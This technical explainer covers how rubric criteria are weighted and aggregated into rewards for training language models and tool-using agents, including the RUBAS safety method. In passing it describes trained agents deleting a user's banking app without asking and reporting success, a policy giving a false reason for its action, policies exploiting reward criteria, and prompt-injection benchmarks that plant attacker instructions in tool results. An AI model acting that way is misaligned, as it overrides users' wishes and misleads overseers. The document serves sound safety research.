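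A's score depends on the fourth criterion. A shows the multiplication but never adjusts the dose, so it does only half of what the criterion requires. A strict judge would fail it, and A would score 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. A lenient judge would pass it, and A would score 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. One verdict on one Important criterion thus reverses the ranking, and the lenient judge prefers the answer whose dose is more than five times the reference dose. (Judges often pass compound criteria like this one, for reasons that belong with the evidence on judge reliability.)

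To use the dataset weights, the formula needs a way to handle the −1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a signed version:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion $k$ describes the response and 0 if not. A response earns a positive weight when the description fits and the size of a negative weight when it doesn't, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. (All the weights in their own datasets are positive, so their experiments never use the second sum.)

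The absolute weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 23. B scores (5 + 4 + 1) / 23. A scores (5 + 2 + 3) / 23 from a strict judge and 13/23 from a lenient one.

| Scoring rule | A, strict judge | A, lenient judge | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category weights | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Dataset weights, signed formula | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Zero for any missed Essential criterion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the dataset weights, B can tie with A but never beat it, mainly because the Pitfall is worth only 4% of the total, compared with 17% under the category weights.

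The last row applies the definition of Essential literally. If a response without an Essential item is invalid, it should presumably score nothing, but in a weighted sum it loses only that item's weight. Giving such responses zero would penalise A for its dose, as one might want, but B would also get zero because it never states the formula. B's terse answer with the reference dose would then score the same as A's detailed answer with a much larger dose.

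Such a rule can also leave the policy without a training signal. If 5% of a policy's responses meet every Essential criterion, about 44% of groups of 16 will contain no such response. Every rollout in those groups scores zero, so every advantage is zero. The rule is safer once the policy is good, or when the Essential label is reserved for things that no acceptable answer could omit, which probably excludes the formula in this example.

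### Pitfalls with the wrong sign

The scores above rely on a sensible reading of the Pitfall criterion. Its wording describes a fault, but its category weight is +0.9, so a literal reading would raise the score of an answer that has the fault.

If a program applied +0.9 to the printed wording, A would earn the weight for leaving out the risks, and B would lose it. A would then score 0.55 or 0.68, depending on the fourth criterion, and B would score 0.32. This mistake changes the scores more than the disputed verdict does, and A would outscore B whether the judge is strict or lenient.

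Developers have tried to prevent this in the judge's instructions. *RubricHub* (2026) tells its grader to report whether a criterion is met, "not whether the response is good or not". In one of its examples, a correct response does not meet the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information". *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal tasks, takes several paragraphs to explain the same point, partly because its negative criteria may also describe what a good response would contain. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on treating a type of throat cancer, adds a rule that the judge should return "true" for "fails to mention" only when the information is absent.

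Another approach is to give Pitfalls their own prompt. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, tell the judge that it is looking for a mistake and ask whether the mistake is present. Their code then converts "present" to 0 and "not present" to 1, so the judge never has to work out whether "yes" is good or bad.

Developers can also rewrite the criteria before training. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) includes a prompt that turns "Fails to mention the recommended dose range" into "Mentions the recommended dose range". The prompt forbids double negatives and any change to what the criterion measures.

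That is hard to guarantee for the bicarbonate Pitfall, which describes the risks of overcorrection "if only the full calculated bicarbonate amount is administered". In the negative form, B arguably avoids the Pitfall just by not recommending the full amount. A positive version would require B to mention the risks, and a strict judge might find "to avoid complications" too vague. B's score would then fall from 0.49 to 0.32 even though its answer hadn't changed. It would be better to split the Pitfall into two criteria, one for not recommending the full dose at once and another for explaining why.

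Expert-written rubrics have similar problems. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, describes faults that its physician reviewers found in the original criteria. One criterion described good behaviour but had negative points, which the reviewers changed to +8. For a question about leg cramps, two criteria awarded 9 and 10 points for advice to seek medical care, and two more deducted 9 and 10 points for omitting it, so the choice to give or omit the advice was counted twice.

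### One overall rating instead of a sum

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and the single overall rating implicit aggregation. For the overall rating, the judge receives the criteria and their category labels, with instructions to consider the criteria "holistically" and to rate a response lower if it violates several of them.

In the bicarbonate example, a judge could use this freedom well and give A a 2, however good the arithmetic is, because the full dose at once could be dangerous. In the sum, one fault can outweigh several merits only if it has a very large weight or triggers a rule like the one that gave both answers zero. But the instructions don't ensure that a judge will reason like this, and it might equally well give A a 7 because the calculation is long and looks careful.

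Gunjal and colleagues found that the overall rating worked better in training than the weighted sum, with gains over a plain rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. They describe the weighted sum as easier to control and interpret but possibly brittle, and leave the choice to the developer.

The 31% is the implicit rubric reward's gain over the plain rating, which was the weaker baseline. On the 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, the implicit reward led the plain rating by 12.0 points but the reference-based rating by only 4.2. Neither the implicit reward nor the plain rating used a sum, so the 31% doesn't measure how much better implicit aggregation is than a sum.

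The gain from rubrics also varies with the judge, and "up to 31%" is the top of a wide range. In a separate comparison on medical data, training with rubric-based ratings scored 27.9%, against 25.3% for plain ratings, when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The scores were 25.0% and 24.9% with Qwen-14B, and 26.7% and 22.0% with Qwen-7B.

On its blog, Scale AI calls implicit aggregation "proven more effective than simple point-summing" and describes using it to train a small model on 51 legal cases, with a test set of 41. The model's accuracy rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, just above GPT-4.1's 76.92%. These percentages match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39 cases, but no whole numbers out of 41. If 39 cases were scored, the trained model gained three cases and beat GPT-4.1 by one. The blog reports no run with a weighted sum, so the result is no evidence about which form of aggregation is better.

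The blog also says that developers can trace every reward signal back to explicit criteria. This is true when the reward is a weighted sum. When the judge gives an overall rating instead, it may also score each criterion, as it does in Scale AI's system, but the rating need not follow from those scores. A developer who changes a criterion from Essential to Optional can calculate the exact effect on a weighted sum, but has to rerun the judge to see the effect on an overall rating.

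However, an overall rating requires far fewer requests to the judge. Yazdani and colleagues ask for one verdict per request. With 32 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and long rubrics, this came to about 7,700 requests per training step on medical data. Judging took about 1,450 of the 2,270 seconds in a typical step. One overall rating per rollout would need 256 requests. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) uses implicit aggregation for this reason.

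As a middle option, the judge can return all the verdicts in one call and a program can add them up, as in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). This keeps the sum transparent and takes about as much compute as a rating, but the judge can no longer consider each criterion in isolation.

### What the labels add

If importance categories help, removing them should make the trained policy worse. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, using rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers.

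| Rubric | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria, no category labels | 38.8% |
| All criteria except Pitfalls | 37.2% |
| All criteria with labels | 37.2% |

Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points, which suggests that the policy learns something from the less important criteria. Removing the labels appears to have raised it by 1.6 points. That gain is probably within the variation between runs, since similar set-ups in the same paper differ by more than a point, so it isn't enough to conclude that labels are harmful. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that they help. The researchers report minimal differences from weights or Pitfalls.

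The bicarbonate example shows how this could happen. If all seven criteria have a weight of 1, A scores 3/7 (0.43) or 4/7 (0.57) and B scores 3/7 (0.43), which to two decimal places are the same scores as with the dataset weights. Weights change the ranking only when two responses fail criteria of quite different importance. Even without labels, a judge that gives an overall rating may also be able to treat the dose as more important than an interpretation of the base deficit.

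Removing the Pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that good Pitfalls are hard to write because the writer must predict what the policy will get wrong. The example suggests two more reasons, although the experiment can't separate them. Some Pitfalls have confusing signs, and some, like the one about overcorrection, largely repeat a positive criterion that is still in the rubric.

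### Criteria that overlap

Chen and colleagues define a rubric's criteria as "mutually independent units", but the seven bicarbonate criteria are far from independent. Recommending a partial dose, justifying it and mentioning the risks of overcorrection are all about caution, and a response that does one will usually do the others. The formula and the worked multiplication also tend to appear together.

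B meets every criterion about caution and no others. The caution criteria are worth 2.6 in total under the category weights, and the other criteria are worth 2.7. A and B were therefore bound to have close scores, and the individual weights have little to do with it. Caution counts for 49% of the reward because the rubric-writing model included the idea in three criteria, not because anyone chose that share.

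Overlap also weakens the statistical case for having many criteria. With this rubric's category weights, the formula of Bhattarai and colleagues gives an effective number of about 6.4 for the seven criteria if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge always made the same error on all the criteria about caution, and likewise on the two about the calculation, the effective number would be about 2.7, and the variance of the reward would be more than twice as large as with independent errors.

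Overlap in real rubrics seems to be a problem in particular pairs and clusters of criteria rather than across whole rubrics. Yazdani and colleagues had a judge mark 48 rollouts for each of many prompts and measured how strongly the verdicts on different criteria correlated. The average correlation was low, from 0.04 on medical rubrics to 0.12 on the science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. Pairs with similar wording were more often redundant. In 14% to 24% of them, the verdicts correlated more strongly than their shared dependence on overall quality could explain, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance.

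Low correlation can also make the reward for a response depend heavily on which criteria the rubric's author happened to include. The same researchers split each rubric randomly into halves and ranked the rollouts by each half. On the science rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, the two rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Ties account for some of this, because each half of a seven-item rubric has only three or four criteria, but the choice of criteria must still matter a good deal.

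Yazdani and colleagues propose replacing the sum with a method from educational testing that treats each criterion like an exam question, with a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$ (how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones). A response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ with probability $\Phi(a_j(z-b_j))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior assumption that most responses are near average. Two responses with 10 points out of 23 can get different rewards, because meeting a hard criterion gives different evidence about quality than meeting an easy one.

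On a 4-billion-parameter model, the method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points compared with a weighted sum. On two other models the difference was at most 0.2 points either way, and every result comes from a single training run. The method also assumes that all the verdicts reflect one underlying quality. A is better at calculation and B at caution, so it isn't obvious that they have a true order on one scale.

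A simpler response to overlap is to vary which criteria count. Yang and colleagues drop a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy can't rely on any one criterion. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three about caution disappear together only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards caution. The researchers therefore group criteria with similar wording and drop each group as a block, which in this case would remove all three half the time. Dropping blocks gave better results than dropping criteria independently in both domains they tested.

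### How group normalisation changes the weights

So far the weights have applied to the reward, but the policy learns from the advantage. GRPO computes the advantage by normalising the reward, which can remove a weight entirely.

Suppose that the rollouts in a group differ on only one criterion, with weight $w$ in a rubric of total weight $W$. The reward of rollout $i$ is then $r_i = a + (w/W)\,c_i$, where $a$ is the same for the whole group and $c_i$ is the verdict. Subtracting the mean removes $a$. The standard deviation of the rewards is $w/W$ times the standard deviation of the verdicts, so dividing by it gives

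$$A_i = \frac{(w/W)(c_i - \bar{c})}{(w/W)\,\text{std}(c)} = \frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\text{std}(c)}$$

and the weight has cancelled. If one rollout in four meets the criterion, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the criterion is Essential or Optional.

When several criteria vary, their relative weights matter. Suppose that, of four rollouts, one meets only an Essential criterion, one only an Optional criterion, one both and one neither. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, their advantages are 0.67, −0.67, 1.25 and −1.25. With equal weights, the first two would both be 0. The labels therefore determine which of two partly good responses is encouraged, if the group contains both kinds.

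This means that once the policy meets the Essential criteria every time, only the lesser criteria still vary, and differences in style produce updates as large as differences in safety did earlier. *MetaRubric* criticises fixed weights for a different reason, which is that mastered criteria keep their share of the reward. This is correct, but under GRPO they do not keep their share of the advantage.

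Yang and colleagues prove a related result, that any positive divisor shared by every rollout in a group cancels out. Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight therefore makes rewards comparable between prompts but has no effect on a GRPO update. The same reasoning applies to the signed formula, whose numerator is the ordinary weighted sum plus a constant, the total size of the negative weights. As long as the ordinary formula's total weight is positive, the two formulas give identical advantages. The signed formula is still useful for reporting scores and for training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation.

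Normalisation also exaggerates close contests. If a group contained only A and B, the advantages would be +1 and −1. B would get the +1 for its 0.11 lead with the strict judge, and A would get it for its 0.02 lead with the lenient one. Adding a third response that meets every criterion makes this much less serious. The advantages are then −0.91 for A, −0.49 for B and 1.39 for the complete answer with the strict judge, and −0.67, −0.75 and 1.41 with the lenient one. Training now discourages both flawed answers with either judge, so the disputed verdict matters most when the policy can't yet produce a good answer.

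Some methods adjust the weights for each group of rollouts to emphasise criteria that distinguish between responses. *RuACT* (2026) includes one such method as a baseline. It multiplies each weight by $1 + 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of rollouts that meet the criterion, so the weight rises by half if the group splits evenly and stays the same if every rollout meets the criterion. Yang and colleagues tried POW3R, a published method of this type, on medical prompts. Late in training, a stronger judge that was not used in training scored the policy at 27.0%, compared with 28.2% with the original weights. They suspect that reweighting put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

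### Normalising each criterion separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, change the order of operations. GRPO adds up the rewards and then normalises the total. GDPO normalises each reward within the group first, multiplies it by its weight, and then adds up the results:

$$A^{(i)} = w_1 A_1^{(i)} + \dots + w_n A_n^{(i)}$$

A final step normalises these totals across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

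The paper's basic example has two rollouts per group and two pass-or-fail rewards. The reward totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, although the totals differ more in the second group. These figures use the sample standard deviation, so they are smaller than the ±1 above. GDPO gives ±0.71 for the first group and ±1.41 for the second.

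Another of their examples doesn't work as described. Three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. Liu and colleagues say GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. GDPO preserves more distinctions than GRPO, but it gives no signal when two equally weighted rewards conflict completely.

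If each rubric criterion were treated as a separate reward, GDPO would restore the weights that GRPO cancels. If one rollout in four meets an Optional criterion and nothing else varies, its advantage before the batch step is 0.3 × 1.73, or 0.52, compared with 1.73 for an Essential criterion. The batch step divides both by the same number. In the group of A and B, using the same standard deviation as before, B's advantage would be +0.6 with the strict judge and −0.1 with the lenient one, instead of +1 and −1. The disputed verdict would still change the sign, but the update in favour of A would be small.

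However, normalising each criterion separately introduces its own distortion, because a criterion counts for more when few rollouts meet it. In a group of 16, the only rollout to meet an Optional criterion gets 0.3 × 3.87, or 1.16. A rollout that meets an Essential criterion gets 1.0 if half the group meets it. The first rollout gets the larger reward even if the judge was wrong to say it met the criterion.

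Liu and colleagues didn't test for this, because their rewards come from programs rather than a judge with a list of criteria. On a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which should also preserve weights, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the required format. *APE* (2026), which trains models to improve prompts for image generation, comes closer to a rubric. It uses GDPO when a judge model scores several test points for each image.

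Even with separate normalisation, weights may not produce the intended priorities. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under a length limit. Staying under the limit was much easier to learn than answering correctly. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often responses were too long, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect. A developer who labels correctness Essential and brevity Optional could likewise find that the lower weight on brevity makes little difference.

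Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The same idea gives a milder version of the rule that gave A and B zero. A response could keep its credit for each Essential criterion it meets, but get credit for the other categories only if it meets all the Essential ones. A and B would still tie, at 1.0/5.3, or 0.19, but any answer that gave both the formula and the reference dose would score at least 0.38.

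## Four dimensions of agent behaviour

An importance category shows how much a criterion matters, but not which aspect of behaviour it tests. Developers need to know both when the policy is an agent, meaning that it acts by calling tools. An agent can choose a dangerous tool, pass private data to a harmless one, or use its tools safely but reveal a password in its final message. Behavioural dimensions are labels that sort criteria by aspect. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train agents with four of them in *RUBAS*.

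| Dimension | What it covers | Typical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | Which tools the agent calls, how often and in what order | Required tools, forbidden tools, limits on calls |
| Argument safety | The inputs it passes to tools | No passwords, amounts within a range |
| Response safety | Its final message to the user | Forbidden text, length limits, refusal where required |
| Helpfulness | Whether it completes a legitimate task | Necessary calls made, expected result reported |

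The checks cover the whole trajectory, but each rollout gets a single reward, so this is a process reward without step-level scores.

### From a template to a reward

GPT-5.1 writes a rubric for each training instance by filling in reusable templates. One template is `must_call_tool(t)`, where `t` is a tool. If the task needs a web search, GPT-5.1 sets `t` to `search_web`, and the criterion becomes "the trajectory calls `search_web`". A program checks the tool calls and returns 1 if the trajectory meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Another program discards any rubric that refers to nonexistent tool parameters.

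The verdicts within a dimension form a weighted average, which the method rescales to run from −1 to 1. A second weighted average combines the dimensions:

$$r_i = 2\,\frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}} - 1, \qquad R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the verdict on criterion $j$ of dimension $i$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is that criterion's weight, and $w_i$ is the weight of the dimension. A rollout that meets half of a dimension's criteria by weight scores 0 on that dimension.

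The dimension weights depend on whether a request is harmful, sensitive or benign. A harmful request would break a safety policy or cause real damage if the agent carried it out. A sensitive request is legitimate, but mistakes could have serious consequences or expose private data. All other requests are benign.

| Dimension | Weight if benign | Weight if sensitive | Weight if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
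| Tool-use safety | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Argument safety | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response safety | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Helpfulness | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.1 can also switch off a dimension that is irrelevant to an instance, which sets its weight to zero.

Some criteria are strict, meaning the agent must never break them. If it breaks one, a penalty replaces the score for that whole dimension, however many other criteria the rollout meets. The other three dimensions keep their scores.

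The reward also includes two fixed values. A rollout that hits the token limit before it finishes gets −0.5, regardless of its rubric. A finished rollout with an empty reasoning trace loses 0.6, because Loye and colleagues wanted to stop the policy from skipping its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. The penalty depends only on whether the trace is empty, not on its content.

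Among finished rollouts, rescaling rubric scores to the range from −1 to 1 has no effect on a GRPO update, since it stretches and shifts every reward in the group alike. It does affect how those scores compare with the fixed rewards. Without strict criteria, a finished rollout that meets a quarter of the rubric by weight earns −0.5, the same as an unfinished one. Failing to finish therefore scores better than finishing and meeting less than a quarter of the rubric, which is a slightly odd incentive for a policy that can't yet find a safe response.

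### One trajectory under two request types

In one of Loye and colleagues' test cases, a user short of storage asks a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps. Several of the trained policies listed the apps, deleted a camera app and a banking app, and reported success. The RUBAS policy asked the user which apps to delete.

The rubric below is invented, but it uses the kinds of checks RUBAS allows. It assumes the agent has a tool called `ask_user`. The policy that asks does so in its final message and never calls `delete_apps`.

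| Dimension | Criterion | Weight in dimension | Deletes | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | Any call to `delete_apps` comes after a call to `ask_user` | 3 | not met | met |
| Tool-use safety | Calls only tools on the list provided | 1 | met | met |
| Argument safety | Passes no banking app to `delete_apps` | 1 | not met | met |
| Argument safety | Passes at most three apps to `delete_apps` | 1 | met | met |
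| Response safety | The final message contains no password or card number | 1 | met | met |
| Helpfulness | The final message reports how much space is free | 1 | met | not met |

The trajectory that deletes the apps meets a quarter of the tool-use criteria by weight, so it scores 2 × 0.25 − 1, or −0.5, on tool-use safety. It scores 0 on argument safety and 1 on each of the other two dimensions. If the request counts as sensitive, its reward is

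$$\frac{2.5(-0.5) + 2.0(0) + 1.5(1) + 2.5(1)}{8.5} \approx 0.32$$

and if the request counts as benign, the same trajectory earns

$$\frac{0.5(-0.5) + 0.5(0) + 0.5(1) + 3.0(1)}{4.5} \approx 0.72$$

The asking trajectory scores 1, 1, 1 and −1 on the four dimensions, which gives 0.41 under the sensitive weights and −0.33 under the benign ones. So training favours asking when the request is labelled "sensitive" and deleting when it is labelled "benign", even though the request and the rubric are the same. The policy doesn't see the label when it acts, so it has to learn from many examples which requests call for caution.

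Making the first criterion strict lowers the reward for deleting the apps, but not below zero. If the penalty is −1 (an assumption for this example), the reward falls from 0.32 to 0.18 under the sensitive weights and from 0.72 to 0.67 under the benign ones. It stays positive because the penalty lowers the score on only one dimension, and the scores on the others outweigh it.

Loye and colleagues present the real case as evidence that RUBAS teaches a policy to detect the risk of data loss, but the reasoning trace they print doesn't mention that risk. The trace instead justifies asking with the claim that no tool reports an app's size, although `search_apps` returned sizes to the policies that called it. Asking was right here, but the stated reason was wrong, and RUBAS doesn't score reasons.

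### What programs can and cannot check

Programs make every check in RUBAS except whether a message is a refusal. A program gives the same verdict every time, and a confident tone doesn't affect it, so this design removes most of the errors that a language-model judge would add. Keyword rules miss indirect refusals and misclassify requests for clarification as refusals, so Loye and colleagues use a small safety model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, to detect refusals. This exception matters because most rubrics for harmful requests should require a refusal, and harmful requests make up 85% of the training set.

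Programs also limit what a criterion can check. The checks on text use regular expressions, which match particular patterns of characters. GPT-5.1's instructions warn against forbidding a word like "drugs", because it also appears in "Sorry, I can't help with drugs". They ask for patterns that only an unsafe response would contain, such as an exact command. This avoids penalising refusals, but harmful advice in different words would pass. Helpfulness criteria have a similar problem. In the example above, a policy could meet the criterion by reporting free space that doesn't exist. The verdicts may therefore be reliable even when the criteria are poor substitutes for what the developer cares about.

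### Results on three models

The training set has 2,353 synthetic instances, of which 2,000 are harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. They draw on 82 simulated environments with 805 tools. Loye and colleagues trained three open models with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt and at most four turns per rollout.

Risk is the average failure rate on four benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers ten kinds of unsafe agent behaviour, and AgentHarm consists of openly malicious requests. InjecAgent hides an attacker's instructions in tool results, while the part of AgentSecurityBench used here puts them directly into the prompt. Utility is accuracy on 2,501 function-calling tasks.

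Two of the baselines also used GRPO but had coarser rewards. For a harmful request, the rule-based reward is 1 if the policy refuses without calling a tool and 0 otherwise. The guard-model reward is 1 if Qwen3Guard classifies the final response as safe and −1 otherwise.

| Model | Risk before | Rule-based | Guard model | RUBAS | Utility before | Utility, RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 15.9% | 83.7 | 79.5 |
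| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 24.8% | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | broke down | broke down | 28.2% | 68.4 | 71.0 |

RUBAS had its strongest result on Qwen3-8B, where it cut the average risk by more than two thirds and beat the rule-based reward by 8.3 points, but utility fell by 4.2 points. The rule-based policy kept slightly more utility, at 80.8. On Qwen3-14B, RUBAS beat the rule-based reward by only 1.6 points. This lead could easily be due to chance, because the figures come from one training run each, apart from the runs that broke down. Most of the improvement on both Qwen models seems to come from reinforcement learning on these instances with any sensible reward, and the rubric adds a clear gain only on the smaller model.

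The results also vary widely around the average. On Qwen3-8B, RUBAS brought AgentHarm to 0% and InjecAgent to 0.1%, but attacks in the prompt still succeeded 47.3% of the time. On Qwen3-14B, these attacks succeeded 78.0% of the time, about as often as with the rule-based reward.

On GLM-4.7-Flash, both coarse rewards produced policies that repeated text or stopped calling tools, with a utility of 0%. Runs with two other random seeds also failed. A third baseline, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, failed on this model too. Loye and colleagues plausibly attribute the failures of the coarse rewards to a lack of detailed feedback, but they didn't isolate the cause. A policy that never calls a tool can earn the full rule-based reward on the 85% of instances that are harmful, and the RUBAS rubrics for most harmful requests also reward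 avoiding tools.

Training and testing overlap somewhat. The researchers took 565 of their tool names from Agent-SafetyBench and 112 from InjecAgent. They wrote new implementations and used none of the test prompts, so this is a mild concern, and it should affect the other GRPO baselines similarly.

### Whether the dimensions do what their names suggest

Loye and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with one dimension removed at a time. The safety score here is 100 minus the average risk.

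| Reward | Safety | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| All four dimensions | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Without response safety | 72.1 | nearly unchanged |
| Without tool-use safety | 78.4 | nearly unchanged |
| Without argument safety | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Without helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4 |

Three of the dimensions behave as expected. Removing response safety, the only dimension with a model-based check, reduces safety the most. Unexpectedly, removing argument safety made the policy 6.2 points safer, but worse at calling functions. Loye and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and utility. They write that without these criteria the policy gets less direct supervision over whether its arguments are appropriate, which can make it less reliable at completing tasks. On this evidence, "argument quality" might be a better name. A developer who raised the weight of argument safety to make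 an agent safer could make it less safe.

The usefulness of the labels also depends on whether GPT-5.1 writes consistent rubrics. The researchers checked this on 200 training instances, 100 of them harmful, 50 sensitive and 50 benign. They revised GPT-5.1's rubrics by hand, scored eight rollouts per instance with each version, and compared the average scores. On the scale from −1 to 1, scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from scores from the revised rubrics by 0.115 on average. The difference was 0.127 for Gemini-3-Pro's rubrics and 0.136 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's. The revised rubrics were generally stricter.

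GPT-5.1 had an advantage in this comparison because the human versions started from its drafts. When it wrote the rubrics five times, pairs of its versions differed by 0.120, about as much as the original differed from the human revision. The difference was 0.07 on harmful requests but about 0.17 on sensitive and benign ones. In the phone example, asking scored only 0.09 higher than deleting under the sensitive weights.

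The comparison with 0.09 is only rough. A new rubric might shift both rollouts' scores by the same amount, leaving their order and advantages unchanged. It might also reverse their order without changing the average over eight rollouts. GRPO trains on score differences within a group, so testing whether the rubrics rank the eight rollouts alike would have been more informative.

### Standards that depend on the request

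OpenAI's 2024 paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* already used separate rules for refusals and compliance, so the standard depended on the request. For example, complying is ideal when the question is harmless but unacceptable when the user asks for criminal advice. RUBAS keeps this idea but adds tool calls and arguments, and uses new criteria for every instance.

OpenAI's method scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness, while training on human safety labels scored 91.7. A model trained only to be helpful, with no safety training at this stage, scored 95.8, 1.3 points below OpenAI's method. Training on the human labels therefore lowered the combined score, mainly because the model refused safe requests.

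A standard that depends on the request can fail when the request is misclassified. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, also from OpenAI, give an example with o3, a model trained to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. It fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound, then refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. Their alternative focuses on whether the output itself is safe.

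A rubric can also describe what would make a response to one prompt unsafe. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with DiagSafe, a benchmark of 3,489 prompts in Chinese and English. Each prompt has an average of 4.5 safety items, which each name a specific harm and list exemptions, such as a neutral explanation of a concept. A response is unsafe if any item applies and no exemption does. Eight separate items rate usefulness from 0 to 3.

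Li and colleagues compared this with a judge that received only general instructions to classify responses as safe or unsafe. They used 236 responses with human labels.

| Judge | General instructions | Policy for the prompt's category | Rubric for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.29% | 86.86% | 95.34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.51% | 82.63% | 89.41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.17% | 84.75% | 90.25% |

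With the rubric, Hy3's correct verdicts rose from 206 to 225. Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, which may have helped it, but the other two judges improved as well. The middle column shows that a detailed policy for the whole category made little difference. The judges did better when a model had already worked out what the policy meant for the specific prompt. They also agreed with one another on at least 93% of responses with the rubric, compared with 80% to 91% with the general instructions.

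DiagSafe only evaluates conversations. It has no tool calls, and nobody has yet shown that its items would make a good training reward.

### Choosing weights for the dimensions

Loye and colleagues chose their dimension weights by hand. They also tried letting GPT-5.1 choose weights for each instance, and the results were similar. The fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, and utility differed by at most one point. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found that importance labels made little difference, although here both options used weights. Loye and colleagues compared the options on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, which slightly favours the option they kept.

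OpenAI fitted its weights to data instead. Its total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and $\phi_i$ are features such as the probability that the response is judgmental. A language model wrote responses of known quality for each prompt, including ideal refusals, judgmental refusals and responses with forbidden content. The researchers then fitted the weights so that the total would rank these responses correctly. This deals directly with the danger that a helpful but harmful response outscores a refusal, at least for responses like the synthetic ones.

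Equal weights are another option. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with four rewards, for whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two are consistent, and whether the answer offers something useful. They fixed the first reward's weight at 1 and varied the other three. Emphasising consistency (1:4:1) or usefulness (1:1:4) made training unstable and led to worse safety scores. Training with equal weights was stable and produced the best scores.

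Equal weights may not be best everywhere. RUBAS weights helpfulness six times as heavily as each of the other dimensions on benign requests, and its training remained stable on all three models. Sun and colleagues' four rewards also overlap, since a response with harmful content will often be inconsistent with reasoning that identified the danger. But their other experiments show that the rewards aren't interchangeable. Their 7-billion-parameter model resisted 98.4% of a set of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around safety training), compared with 66.4% without the reward for avoiding harmful content and 93.2% without the consistency reward.

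### What one total hides

The DPO version of GLM-4.7-Flash has the lowest average risk, at 6.9% compared with 28.2% for RUBAS. This is because DPO left the model unable to call tools, so it can't misuse them. Loye and colleagues avoid mistaking this failure for safety by reporting utility separately. A training reward can't keep the two measures separate, because GRPO requires one number per rollout.

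RUBAS gives helpfulness zero weight on harmful requests, so it can't make up for failures on other dimensions. On sensitive requests, helpfulness has the same weight as tool-use safety, so full marks for one cancel a complete failure on the other. On benign requests, a fully helpful rollout that fails all three safety dimensions still earns (3.0 − 1.5) / 4.5, or 0.33. An agent that books a meeting correctly but sends the user's password to the calendar service could score well on this scale.

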